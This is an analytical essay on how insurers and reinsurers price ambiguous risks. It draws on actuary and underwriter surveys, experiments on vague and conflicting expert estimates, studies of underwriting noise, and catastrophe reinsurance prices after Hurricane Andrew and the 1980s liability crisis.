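*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports the actuaries' answers alongside surveys of underwriters and reinsurers. The researchers sent the underwriter survey to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them, a response rate of 23% for companies and 19% for individuals. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) is devoted to the underwriters.

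Every underwriter priced an unnamed peril and one specific risk: either earthquake damage to a factory, or the liability of someone whose underground tank of toxic chemicals might leak. Each risk came in four forms. The experts either agreed on the probability or disagreed widely about it, and the loss was either a known amount or anywhere in a range around the same best estimate. These are the prices for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, where the uncertain loss could be anything from nothing to $2 million and the expected loss is always $10,000:

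| What the underwriter knew | Unnamed peril | Earthquake | Leaking tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss known | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Probability known, loss uncertain | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Probability ambiguous, loss uncertain | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

The top row shows a problem with inferring probabilities from prices. The underwriters knew that all the experts put the chance of a leak at 1%, and they were told to leave out expenses, commissions and profit. They still asked for $17,500, from which an observer who assumed no loads would infer a probability of 1.75%. When the probability and the loss were both vague, the price rose to $32,300. About a third of that price's excess over the expected loss was therefore present before the researchers introduced any vagueness.

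Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that the underwriters ignored part of the instructions and considered the policy alongside the others on their books. This would make the load in the top row a charge for capital or for the risk of insolvency. It might also help explain why they charged more to cover the earthquake than the unnamed peril, even with everything known. An earthquake that wrecks one factory probably damages its neighbours too, so an underwriter thinking about a real book of business would have good reason to charge more for it. In *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review for the insurance industry, Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign of insurers' unease with catastrophes.

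Underwriters may also have drawn on what they knew about real tanks. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that at least a quarter of US underground tanks were corroded and leaking, so 1% may have seemed absurdly low. The ambiguity effect still holds, though, because disagreement among experts raised the price by about 54% for the tank and 53% for the unnamed peril, about which nobody could have had outside knowledge.

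In the underwriter survey, each underwriter saw all four forms of a risk together, and the contrast may have encouraged them to vary their prices. The warranty survey largely avoided this problem because each actuary saw only one version. The underwriter survey's samples were small too, with 23 to 32 underwriters for each column of prices.

### What reinsurers priced and what they declined

For the third survey, the researchers tried to reach the whole American industry of reinsurance underwriters and specialty underwriters, who take on risks that ordinary insurers turn down. They mailed 1,390 questionnaires and received 123 valid responses, or 9%. Because they had promised anonymity, they couldn't check how the people who didn't respond differed from those who did.

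The loss had a 0.5% probability, so the expected loss on $1 million of cover was $5,000. For an earthquake, the reinsurers' average coverage per dollar corresponded to a price of about $6,900 when the probability and the loss were both known, and $9,800 when both were vague. For a defective batch of products, the price rose from $8,500 to $16,900. But for an unnamed peril with both known, the price was only about $4,200, which is 16% below the expected loss, so an insurer that regularly charged it would lose money even before expenses.

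Some of this apparent underpricing may come from averaging the cover offered per dollar of premium instead of the prices themselves. Suppose one reinsurer quotes $2,500 for $1 million of cover and another quotes $10,000. They offer $400 and $100 of cover per dollar, an average of $250, which converts to a price of $4,000. The average of the two quotes is $6,250. The first method gives the lowest quotes the most weight, so a few very low ones could have pulled the figure below the expected loss. The increases under ambiguity are harder to dismiss, because they appeared for all three risks.

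Kunreuther and colleagues supplemented the reinsurer survey with interviews. They found that when experts disagreed about the probability, or the risk was merely unfamiliar, reinsurers would usually write the policy and perhaps charge more. When reinsurers suspected they were missing an important fact, or couldn't tell how good their information was, they tended to decline at any price. The researchers called these results preliminary. Adverse selection could explain them if the customer knows the missing fact. Reinsurers also worried about whether they could trust the underwriter offering the risk.

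If this is right, a refusal and a high price can come from different kinds of ignorance. One reinsurer may quote four times the expected loss, while another may think the loss is no more likely but refuse to quote because it distrusts the application form. CSIS blames insurers' retreat on ignorance about customers' AI systems, which is the kind of ignorance these reinsurers would not price.

Six actuaries also wrote back that they would not insure the warranty, while 463 quoted a price. All six had received ambiguous versions, and five of those versions also involved a shared flaw. Only a quarter of all versions had both features, so if the scenario had made no difference, the chance of at least five of the six refusals coming from that quarter would have been about 1 in 200. Still, well over 200 other actuaries with ambiguous versions quoted a price. Disagreement among experts seldom led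 to refusal, which fits with what the reinsurers said in the interviews.

### Loads on top of loads

Each group answered the surveys separately, but in practice several people work on a price in turn. An underwriter who doesn't realise that the actuary has already allowed for ambiguity may allow for it again, and the reinsurer may then do the same.

The leaking tank has an expected loss of $10,000. If each of the three in turn adds 25%, as the actuary with the "conf factor" did, the price rises to $12,500, then $15,625 and finally $19,531, which is 95% above the expected loss. An outsider who assumed the price included no loads would put the chance of a leak at nearly 2%, although all three started from 1%. This can happen even if none of them is especially averse to ambiguity.

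This calculation assumes that the reinsurer's addition applies to the whole risk. If the insurer passes on only 40% of the risk, the total increase is about 72%. Kunreuther and colleagues also did not follow an actual price from actuary to underwriter to reinsurer. They inferred that the loads stack because they found similar loads in all three groups. They recommended that actuaries tell underwriters how much they have added, and that underwriters record their own additions. Vasiljevic and colleagues were still asking for this kind of transparency nearly twenty years later.

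The additions might also partly cancel out. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations* (1993), a comment in the same journal issue as the paper on all three surveys, argued that researchers should consider the politics of decisions inside insurance firms. For instance, an actuary who expects the underwriter to cut the recommended price may raise it in advance, and the final premium would then include less than the sum of everyone's additions.

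### What "best estimate" means

The surveys can show ambiguity aversion only if respondents had the same average probability in mind whether or not the experts agreed. Hogarth and Kunreuther tried to ensure this by calling the figure "your best estimate". But a best estimate can mean the most likely value, which differs from the average when the possible values are lopsided. If the best estimate is 1%, for example, the true probability can be at most one percentage point lower but could be much higher.

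Suppose an underwriter hears that the best estimate for the tank is 1% and that experts disagree widely. The underwriter gives half the weight to 1%, a quarter to 0.2% and a quarter to 5%. The most likely value is still 1%, but the average is 1.8%, so the fair premium for a $1 million loss is $18,000 instead of $10,000. An underwriter with no aversion to ambiguity would therefore raise the price by 80%, more than the 54% increase the survey found for the tank when only the probability was vague.

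The actuaries' median price for the shared flaw requires a more extreme belief. To reach an average of 11.1%, an actuary would have to give about a 10% chance to the component being certain to fail, and otherwise keep the probability of failure at 1%. That belief is not ridiculous for a manufacturing flaw that has baffled the experts, though it seems unlikely that half the respondents held it. Hogarth's own theory makes some upward drift likely. *Ambiguity and Competitive Decision Making* (Hogarth, 1988) uses a model in which people who face a loss give more weight to probabilities above their starting figure than to those below it.

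Giving insurers a range instead of a best estimate doesn't entirely separate aversion to ambiguity from a higher estimate of the risk. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a later experiment that compared a known 1% risk with a range of 0.5% to 2%, whose midpoint is 1.25%. Some of the ambiguity load in the 1990s surveys may therefore reflect a higher estimate. The distinction matters to anyone who reads a premium as a forecast, because only a higher estimate is an opinion about the danger.

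### From a questionnaire to a market

Hogarth and Kunreuther used questionnaires because they could not find real policies that were identical except for ambiguity. In a market, an underwriter who charges more for a vague risk may think the risk is worse. The warranty survey addressed this problem by assigning versions at random, so the actuaries who received ambiguous versions should have been much like the others. Random assignment also makes non-response less of a problem. If nervous actuaries were more likely to reply, prices for every version would be too high, but the difference between versions could still be informative.

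The surveys may not show the actual size of the loads, because nobody lost money by quoting badly, no customer could go elsewhere, and the questionnaire took the actuaries about 15 minutes. Hogarth and Kunreuther expected ambiguity to matter less in markets where professionals make the same decision repeatedly and soon learn how it turned out. Car insurance seems to fit that description. But an underwriter who overprices a 1-in-200-year loss may retire before any claim could reveal the mistake, and there is little pressure to change if competitors overprice it too.

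The surveys include one price from an actual deal. In 1986 a large television manufacturer promised Belgian customers their money back if Belgium won the football World Cup, and it was willing to pay about $30,000 to insure against a $300,000 loss. Bookmakers had Belgium at 25 to 1, which implies a probability of 3.8% at most, since bookmakers shorten the odds to make a profit. The expected loss was therefore no more than about $11,500, and the premium was at least two and a half times as large. If the premium had covered only the expected loss, it would have implied a 10% chance of a Belgian victory. But it also had to cover the insurer's expenses, capital and profit, so we can't tell how much of the excess was a charge for ambiguity.

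## Experiments on vague and conflicting expert estimates

Respondents to the surveys of the 1990s were told that experts disagreed, but not what any expert had estimated. Without those estimates, nobody can work out what an insurer indifferent to ambiguity should have charged. Later experiments gave participants expert estimates. Unlike the surveys, they also distinguished between vague experts, who all give the same wide range, and conflicting experts, who each give a precise figure that the others reject.

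The management researcher Laure Cabantous compared vague and conflicting estimates in a survey of 78 French actuaries, published in 2007. The actuaries charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when it was known, and they charged the most when the ambiguity came from conflicting estimates. Earlier work by the psychologist Smithson suggested that people find advisers who contradict each other less credible than advisers who agree that they are unsure, which may explain the difference. If the French result holds generally, open disagreement among experts could raise premiums even when their average estimate stays the same.

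### Pricing 1,000 homes

In 2008 Cabantous and colleagues ran a similar comparison with American insurance staff. Respondents imagined working for an insurer that covered 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms that the insurer regularly used estimated the annual chance of damage. In one version, both firms confidently put it at 1%. In another, both said it was between 0.5% and 2%. In a third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%.

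Each respondent priced three of these scenarios in random order, with a different hazard and a different kind of advice in each. The average premium for one year was $1,281 when the firms agreed, $1,596 (25% more) when they gave a range and $1,668 (30% more) when they disagreed. These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few enormous quotes than ordinary averages are. Both kinds of ambiguity raised the price by a statistically significant amount, though by less than in the earlier surveys.

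The French result did not recur. Insurers' quotes were only 4.5% higher when expert estimates conflicted than when they were vague, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With conflicting estimates, quotes were 14% higher for hurricanes and 9% higher for floods, but 8% lower for fires. Cabantous and colleagues report that only the fire result was significant, with a p-value of 0.049. That p-value is puzzling, because the quotes varied so much that an 8% gap between groups of 29 and 25 people should often arise by chance.

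The sample was also odd for a study of pricing. Of the 80 respondents, 52 were actuaries and only three were underwriters, and nearly four fifths had five years' experience or less in their jobs. Respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, and the response rate is unknown because trade associations advertised the survey to their members.

### What averaging alone would do

Cabantous and colleagues used 1% for the version with agreement because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. But expected claims depend on the ordinary average, which is 1.25%. In the earlier example of 1,000 homes, an insurer that gives the two estimates equal weight expects to pay $1,250 per home, 25% more than the $1,000 it expects when both firms estimate 1%. So an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would also have raised its price by 25%.

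The last two columns of this table are not in the paper. They divide its premiums by the expected loss under equal weights.

| What the firms said | Geometric mean | Median | Expected loss | Geometric mean ÷ expected loss | Median ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Both 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,250 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| One 0.5%, one 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,250 | 1.33 | 1.54 |

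After allowing for averaging, vagueness has no effect and conflict adds about 4%, measured by the geometric means. Measured by the medians, vagueness adds 20% and conflict adds 54%.

The two measures differ because respondents seem to have set prices in different ways. When the firms agreed, the median respondent charged exactly the expected loss, but the mean price was $1,632, so a minority must have been charging much more already. Ambiguity raised the median price above the expected loss without raising that minority's prices in the same proportion. When the firms disagreed, the median price was $1,925, close to the $2,000 an insurer would charge by using only the higher loss estimate. For floods, the median was exactly $2,000.

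In the accepted manuscript, Cabantous and colleagues tried to account for averaging by subtracting the expected loss from each premium. For the ambiguous versions they subtracted $1,125, but 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. Their tables show an average load of $632 when the firms agreed, $982 for the range and $948 for conflict. Subtracting $1,250 lowers the last two to $857 and $823. Respondents still added about $200 more under ambiguity, but most of that difference disappears if they were adding a percentage of the expected loss, because the loads come to 63% when the firms agreed, 69% for the range and 66% for conflict.

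The published version of the paper uses $1,250, and its evidence for aversion is weaker. For one-year policies, the p-values rise from 0.001 to 0.032 for vagueness and 0.038 for conflict. Respondents also priced a policy that fixed the premium for 20 years, for which neither difference remains significant.

An insurer that has misjudged the odds can correct the price of a one-year policy at renewal, but it is committed to a 20-year price. If respondents feared being stuck with a mistake, they should have charged more for ambiguity on the longer policy. Instead, the geometric means were $1,582 for the range and $1,624 for conflict, both slightly below the one-year figures.

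Capital could account for some of the rest. The paper describes the prices as pure premiums, which would leave out the cost of capital, but the question in its appendix told respondents to exclude only administrative costs, so they may have included it. Consider an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity, independent losses and the same capital rule as in the earlier example. When the chance of a loss is known to be 1%, it needs enough to pay 19 claims and charges $1,190 per home. When the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, it charges $1,560, or 31% more. That is slightly more than the respondents' average increase for either kind of ambiguity.

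The averaging objection isn't decisive, however, because 1.25% is not the only neutral reading of the advice. An insurer might think that modelling firms are as likely to estimate twice the true risk as half of it. If it spread its belief evenly from 0.5% to 2% on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 1.08%, and a fair premium would be $1,080. The geometric mean for the range would then include an extra load of about 15%.

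People may not weigh two estimates equally either. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) asked people to choose between possible losses when two advisers gave either the same range or different precise figures. They asked which known probability of loss each person found exactly as bad as the ambiguous one. When the advisers disagreed, the answers did not fit the assumption that people take the midpoint. People seemed to give extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty, and a second experiment that asked directly about beliefs supported this explanation.

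That finding doesn't reveal which modelling firm respondents in the insurance experiment believed, because neither firm claimed that damage was certain or impossible. It does show that the same premium can have two explanations. A quote of $1,500 fits someone who thinks the firm with the higher estimate is twice as likely to be right, but it fits equally well an α-maxmin insurer with α at two thirds, who is cautious and has no view about which firm is right.

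### Doubts about the forecasters

Cabantous and colleagues also asked respondents what they thought of the modelling firms. They expected conflicting estimates to make the firms look incompetent and vague estimates to make the task look hard. The results for house fires roughly matched this. All 26 respondents thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 15 of 25 did when the estimates conflicted. The share who agreed that at least one firm had not done its work very well rose from 15% to 44%.

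But fire was the hazard for which respondents charged less when forecasters conflicted than when they were vague, even though they distrusted the conflicting forecasters more. One possible explanation is that insurers have enough fire claims data of their own to dismiss a forecast that looks wrong, whereas a vague range contains no single estimate to dismiss. The experiment did not test this.

For hurricanes, about half of the people who saw both firms agree on 1% called the estimates unusual, compared with about a third of those who saw the firms agree on a range. That difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense if insurers expect hurricane models to be imprecise. For an unfamiliar danger, a confident consensus may lower the price less than an outsider would expect, because the insurer may wonder how the experts could know.

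### Actuaries betting for money

To separate caution from belief, an experiment needs a bet in which a gloomy belief is no reason for a low valuation. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, used Ellsberg's problem, with cards in place of balls. At a world congress of actuaries in Berlin in 2018, they offered 84 actuaries €200 for guessing the colour of a card, and paid one actuary in ten. The researchers believed it was the first paid experiment with such professionals to use simple bets with no insurance story. A comparison group of 125 social science students at Bocconi University in Milan played for €20.

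One deck held equal numbers of red and black cards, and another held 100 cards in unknown proportions. Each person chose the winning colour. Someone who suspected that the unknown deck was mostly red could bet on red, so that suspicion was no reason to avoid the deck. The researchers used a list of choices to find the sure sum that each person considered as good as each bet, and then calculated:

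ambiguity premium = (value of known bet − value of unknown bet) ÷ the larger of the two

The premium averaged 19.0% among the actuaries and 19.1% among the students. Someone with a 19% premium who valued the known bet at €90 would value the unknown one at about €73.

Another pair of bets resembles an insurer's position when two models conflict. The deck held either 25% or 75% red cards. When the actuaries knew that the two mixes were equally likely, they valued the bet about 2% below the plain deck, a gap that could be chance, while the students valued it 14% below. When the actuaries didn't know how likely each mix was, their discount grew to about 11%. So the actuaries could average two models, but they disliked not knowing how much weight each deserved.

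Bosetti, in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, concludes that the aversion to unknown odds looks more like a preference than a computational error. If it were an error, better training might remove it from insurance prices. The evidence suggests that training helps actuaries handle complicated odds without making them more comfortable with unknown ones.

Only 35 of the 74 actuaries who answered every list of choices consistently treated any of the unknown bets differently from the plain deck. For the overall average to be 19%, those 35 must have marked down the fully unknown deck by about 40% on average. If underwriters are divided in the same way, some would add a large ambiguity load to a new risk and others would add none, and a customer who shops around would tend to buy from an underwriter who added none.

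These were bets on winning a prize at roughly even odds, but an insurer mostly worries about small chances of large losses. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often prefer unknown odds when a prize is unlikely, and Baillon and colleagues add that most experiments on losses find people seeking ambiguity. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that many actuaries dislike unknown odds in a way their beliefs can't explain, but the 19% doesn't show how large the load in a premium would be.

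### How far two underwriters differ

All these averages conceal how much individual quotes vary. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a customer who accidentally sent one application to two offices of the same financial firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call this kind of chance variation noise. To measure it, they have several professionals judge the same case separately and calculate for every pair:

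noise index = difference between the two figures ÷ their average

If one person says $600 and another $1,000, the index is 50%. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so the method would also work for a risk with no loss record.

Kahneman took part in such an audit at an insurance company and described it in a 2021 book, also called *Noise*, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The median difference between underwriters pricing identical policies was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*. When senior executives in various industries were asked how much expert judgments would vary, their median answer was 10%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number of underwriters as 48 and illustrates the typical gap with one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700.

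In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, reposted by Thingfinder (2018), Kahneman described the cases as routine, realistic applications to insure financial firms against fraud, judged by people who specialised in such work. Experience may not make such judgements much more consistent. In audits at two financial firms, Kahneman and colleagues found average indexes of 48% and 60%, compared with 46% and 62% among staff with at least five years on the job. They blame a lack of prompt feedback, without which experience makes people more confident but not necessarily more consistent.

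A single quote is therefore a poor guide even to what the underwriter's own colleagues think. Suppose quotes for one case follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median gap of 55% between pairs. Half of all quotes would then be below 67% or above 149% of the typical quote. If the typical quote implied a 1.25% chance of loss, half of the quotes would imply less than 0.84% or more than 1.86%, and one in twenty would fall outside the range of about 0.4% to 4%. No one could detect an ambiguity load of 25% or 30% in one quote, because two colleagues looking at the same file typically differ by more than that.

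If the quotes are independent, the spread of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of quotes, so averaging four quotes halves it. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman as expecting that 12 underwriters would "eliminate the noise" and leave only the bias. That slightly overstates the effect, because averaging 12 quotes would cut the spread by a factor of about 3.5, and half the time the average would still be more than about 11% away from the typical quote. With 50 quotes, that figure falls to about 6%.

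Averaging many underwriters' quotes gives the typical price, which may be far from the expected loss. If every underwriter adds 25% because the odds are vague, the average of a thousand quotes is still 25% too high. Averaging also doesn't remove the cost of capital or the effect of any mistaken belief that underwriters share. Collecting more quotes therefore gives an outsider a more precise estimate of what insurers charge, but doesn't show how much of that price is load.

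Quotes also carry less information when underwriters make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two underwriters' errors, the variance of an average of n quotes is:

variance of one quote × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

If the correlation r between quotes is 0.2, fifty quotes give less information than five independent ones, and so would any larger number. Quotes from underwriters who use the same catastrophe model or look up the same competitor's price could easily be that correlated.

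It is hard to say how noisy prices are for risks with no record at all. Pui and Feddersen (2022) observe in *So, you think you can underwrite?* that behavioural economists have studied underwriters' judgment much less than that of doctors or traders. Quotes for a new risk might vary more than quotes for fraud cover, since underwriters have less to go on. They might instead vary less if every insurer starts from the one price already on the market, in which case close agreement would not show that any of them knew the odds.

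## Prices after catastrophes: scarce capital or changed beliefs

Unlike questionnaires, which record what underwriters would charge for invented risks, market data show what customers paid to insure against real ones. The most informative data come from the years after a disaster, when prices often jump. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers roughly $20 billion. Over the next two years, the price of US catastrophe reinsurance more than doubled.

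Reinsurers may have raised their prices because they learned from Hurricane Andrew that hurricanes do more damage than they had thought. Or their beliefs may have stayed the same, but they had less capital left to back new policies. An outsider could read the higher prices as a forecast of greater losses only in the first case.

### A test using unrelated perils

Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, separated these explanations by looking at prices for perils unrelated to the disaster. A hurricane in Florida may change what reinsurers believe about hurricanes, but it shouldn't change what they believe about earthquakes in California. The hurricane does use up capital that also backs earthquake cover, because the same companies sell both. If earthquake cover becomes more expensive after a hurricane, scarce capital is the more likely cause.

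Suppose hurricane cover and earthquake cover each have an expected loss of $1 million and cost $3 million. After a hurricane, the hurricane cover costs $5 million and the earthquake cover $4 million. The $1 million rise for earthquake cover roughly measures the capital shortage, and the additional $1 million for hurricane cover may reflect what reinsurers learned.

Froot and O'Connell applied this idea to 489 contracts that 37 American insurers bought through the broker Guy Carpenter between 1970 and 1994. One such contract might pay the part of an insurer's losses from a single disaster that fell between $200 million and $300 million. They measured price as the premium divided by the expected loss. To estimate the expected loss, they fitted probability distributions to US catastrophes since 1949, simulated 1,250 years of disasters, and worked out what each contract would have paid.

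These estimates stay the same after a disaster, which creates a trap. If reinsurers decide that hurricanes are twice as likely as they thought and double their premiums, the true price per dollar of expected loss has not changed, but the measured price doubles. The measured amount of cover can also be too low. A rise in price together with a fall in quantity normally means that supply has shrunk, but here it could mean that reinsurers had changed their minds about the danger. The comparison between perils gets around this problem. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

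percentage change in price = a × loss + b × loss × contract's exposure to that kind of loss

Here *a* is the effect on every contract, including those with no exposure to the disaster, and *b* is the extra effect on exposed contracts. Scarce capital should lead to *a* > 0, and learning should lead to *b* > 0.

With disasters classified by region, a $10 billion loss raised the price of all contracts by about 19% over the following year. An insurer that held the entire market in the affected region would have paid only about 4% on top of that. Classifying disasters by type is a better test, because a Florida hurricane may teach reinsurers something about New York hurricanes. On that classification, the general increase was over 40%, and the prices of contracts exposed to the same type of disaster rose no more than the rest. The amount of cover that insurers bought fell by between 5% and 16%,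 depending on the method.

The economist Jeremy Stein, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out a bias in the method. Froot and O'Connell had no separate prices for hurricane and earthquake cover, so they inferred each contract's exposure from the insurer's regional market shares. Errors in those exposures would push b down and probably push a up, making capital look more important than it was. Stein doubted that this could explain such strong results, and was most persuaded by a simpler comparison of insurers after Andrew.

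That comparison is less secure than it looked. According to Froot and O'Connell, prices rose sharply even for insurers with no business in the Southeast, and rose most for those least exposed to hurricanes. But *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot 1999), which Froot wrote alone in the same year, reports the opposite pattern in the same kind of comparison, with premiums rising most for insurers more exposed to hurricanes and the Southeast. Froot still attributes the increases to a capital shortage, because cover shrank most where prices rose most. By the logic of the joint paper, though, learning would also produce that pattern. The case for a capital shortage therefore rests mainly on the regressions.

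A disaster can also make reinsurers less confident in their estimates for other perils. After Andrew, some insurers were surprised by how badly houses in Homestead, Florida, stood up to the wind. A reinsurer surprised in this way might reasonably trust its earthquake estimates less too. As its ambiguity about every peril grew, it would charge more for all of them, and Froot and O'Connell's test would count the whole increase as a capital effect. The test is therefore stronger evidence against learning about one peril as the main cause than against a general loss of confidence.

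The 2005 hurricane season, which included Hurricane Katrina, is a second example. Slides by Froot (2007) compare prices in 2005 and 2006 as multiples of modelled expected loss. The price of cover for US earthquakes causing over $15 billion in losses rose from 1.7 to 3.5 times expected loss, although the hurricanes had revealed nothing about earthquakes. The price of cover for hurricanes causing over $30 billion rose from about 1 to 5.1 times expected loss.

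If the doubling of earthquake prices measures the general shortage of capital, a further factor of about 2.5 in hurricane prices remains to be explained. The 2005 season gave reinsurers reason to change their view of hurricane risk, and they may have done so. But hurricanes were also the peril most likely to ruin a reinsurer that already covered many coastal houses, so each additional hurricane policy required more of the newly scarce capital. Changed beliefs about hurricanes therefore explain at most the factor of 2.5, and possibly much less.

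### Premiums at nine times the expected loss

These studies explain changes in prices better than they explain why prices are so high even in quiet years. Froot examined an unusually well-documented deal from 1997, in which USAA, an insurer that serves American military officers and their families, bought hurricane protection from investors through a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond put up money at the start. If the specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of it. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest and a premium.

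The USAA deal covered 80% of the company's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single hurricane, up to $400 million. The modelling firm AIR put the chance of any payout at 0.97% and the expected loss at 0.63% of the money at risk. Investors received a premium of 5.76 percentage points above a standard bank interest rate, about 9.1 times the expected loss. Anyone who read that premium as a forecast, with no allowance for loads, would have put the expected loss at about nine times AIR's figure.

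In theory, investors should have accepted much less. Hurricanes have little connection with the stock market, so an investor who puts a small part of a large portfolio into such a bond adds almost nothing to the portfolio's risk. Investors in the USAA bond seem to have thought the terms generous, since they applied for about three times as many notes as were for sale.

Traditional reinsurance was expensive too. In 1996 the California Earthquake Authority was about to issue a catastrophe bond when National Indemnity, a reinsurer owned by Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, offered cover for less. National Indemnity still charged $113 million a year, or 6.3 times the expected loss. After the deal was announced, Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million relative to the wider market, so its shareholders apparently thought the price was well above the cost of the risk.

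These multiples depend on a modelled expected loss that could be wrong. Between 1997 and 1999, the modelled expected loss on USAA's bonds fell from 0.63% to 0.44% because AIR had revised its model, even though USAA was insuring slightly more property. Under the 1997 version, the expected loss would have risen. A multiple of nine could therefore partly reflect investors' belief that the model was too optimistic.

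Tomunen (2021) found that actual losses on catastrophe bonds were very close to the losses that models had predicted, which counts against that explanation. But the standard errors were inevitably large because such losses are rare. A bond with a 1% annual chance of loss has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, and a bond with a 2% annual chance still has a 67% chance of doing so. Studying many bonds helps less than their number suggests, because a large share of them may depend on the same few Florida hurricanes.

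Changes in price are easier to interpret than levels. If a model always estimates half the true expected loss, the multiple is always twice as high as it should be, but its percentage changes are still correct. We can also check whether learning from a disaster could have been large enough to explain a price change. Suppose a reinsurer thinks the annual chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. Its average estimate is 1.25%. If the disaster happens, the average rises to 1.7%. Five quiet years then lower it only to about 1.68%, because a quiet year is likely under either estimate.

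Catastrophe reinsurance prices shot up after Hurricane Andrew, then fell to about half their peak by 1998, after several years without a comparable disaster. A sensible revision of beliefs could explain part of the rise but almost none of the fall. Froot allows that the revisions may not have been entirely sensible. AIR revised its model downward during a quiet period, and he wonders whether the firm would have done so if a major disaster had struck.

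More capital can explain some of the fall in prices. At least six large reinsurers set up in Bermuda from 1993 onward with over $7 billion between them. But reinsurance capacity changed surprisingly little between 1995 and the sharpest price drop in 1998. Catastrophe bonds had arrived by then, and though they made up only a few percent of the market, the threat of losing business to them may have made reinsurers quote lower prices. Froot considers eight explanations for high prices and is most convinced by a combination of costly capital and the market power of a few large reinsurers, which could keep prices up by holding back capacity. Froot and O'Connell's companion study of the 1970–94 contracts, *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, concluded that market power was not a complete explanation and that reinsurers' high cost of capital appeared to matter a good deal.

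Buffett's letters to shareholders fit both explanations. He wrote that Berkshire could offer far more cover than anyone else, and that other reinsurers were paying it fees simply to guarantee they could buy cover after a mega-catastrophe. Such a guarantee would be worthless if capital flowed freely into reinsurance whenever prices rose. The arrangement also suggests that a well-funded reinsurer can charge high prices when its rivals are short of money.

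### The liability crisis of the 1980s

Prices for many kinds of insurance rise and fall over several years in what is called the underwriting cycle. Prices rise and insurers restrict what they cover in a hard market, while cover is cheap and easy to find in a soft one. If capital drives this cycle, insurers should earn wider margins when they have less of it. Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, contrasts this prediction with the view that cycles come from delays in reporting claims and in changing rates, in which case margins and capital should be unrelated.

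In *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, Gron (1994) found support for the capital explanation in industry data for 1949 to 1990. Shortages last partly because insurers rebuild their capital slowly. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers raised little from new shares and debt compared with what they had lost, and relied mainly on future profits. Investors don't seem to have been the obstacle, since share prices fell less when insurers issued new shares than when industrial companies did.

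The most dramatic hard market was in American liability insurance, which pays when a customer has to compensate someone else. It lasted from late 1984 to mid-1986 (Logue 1996, *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis*). Cummins and Weiss report that premiums rose by 78% in 1985 and 68% in 1986, so they roughly tripled in two years. Some customers' prices rose by several hundred percent, and many could not buy cover at all.

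A capital shortage is a plausible explanation for this, because insurers had just taken heavy losses, but earlier tests gave it only mixed support, as Cummins and Danzon (1997) report in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*. Winter (1994), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, found that capital explained cycles before 1980 but not the crisis. Gron's results supported the explanation for insurance that settles claims quickly, such as fire cover, but not for general liability, which the crisis hit hardest.

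Cummins and Danzon used data on individual insurers from 1980 to 1988. They measured price as premiums, after expenses and dividends to policyholders, divided by the present value of the claims those premiums would have to cover. Present value matters because an insurer pays the average dollar of a general liability claim about five years after selling the policy, and earns interest in the meantime. At 10% interest, an insurer needs $62 today to pay $100 in five years. If the rate falls to 7%, it needs $71, so its fair premium rises by 15% even if it expects the same claims.

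Measured this way, the price of general liability insurance in 1985 and 1986 was only slightly higher than in calmer years. Most of the increase in premiums came from higher expected claims, a return to normal margins after a price war, and changes in interest rates. Courts had made insurers pay for harm from asbestos and toxic chemicals under old policies, and insurers also raised their forecasts of claims on new ones. By 1987 and 1988, the claims they paid had caught up with those forecasts.

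The firm-level results also went against the capital explanation. Safer insurers charged more, and the losses of the mid-1980s seem to have reduced margins. Cummins and Danzon argue that a policy from a weakened insurer is worth less to the customer, who may never collect on it.

Liability premiums in 1985 were a largely accurate warning of future claims, but the price of earthquake reinsurance after Hurricane Andrew probably was not. In liability insurance, the events that drained insurers' capital were also evidence about future claims. A court ruling that makes an insurer pay asbestos claims on old policies is a good reason to expect more such rulings.

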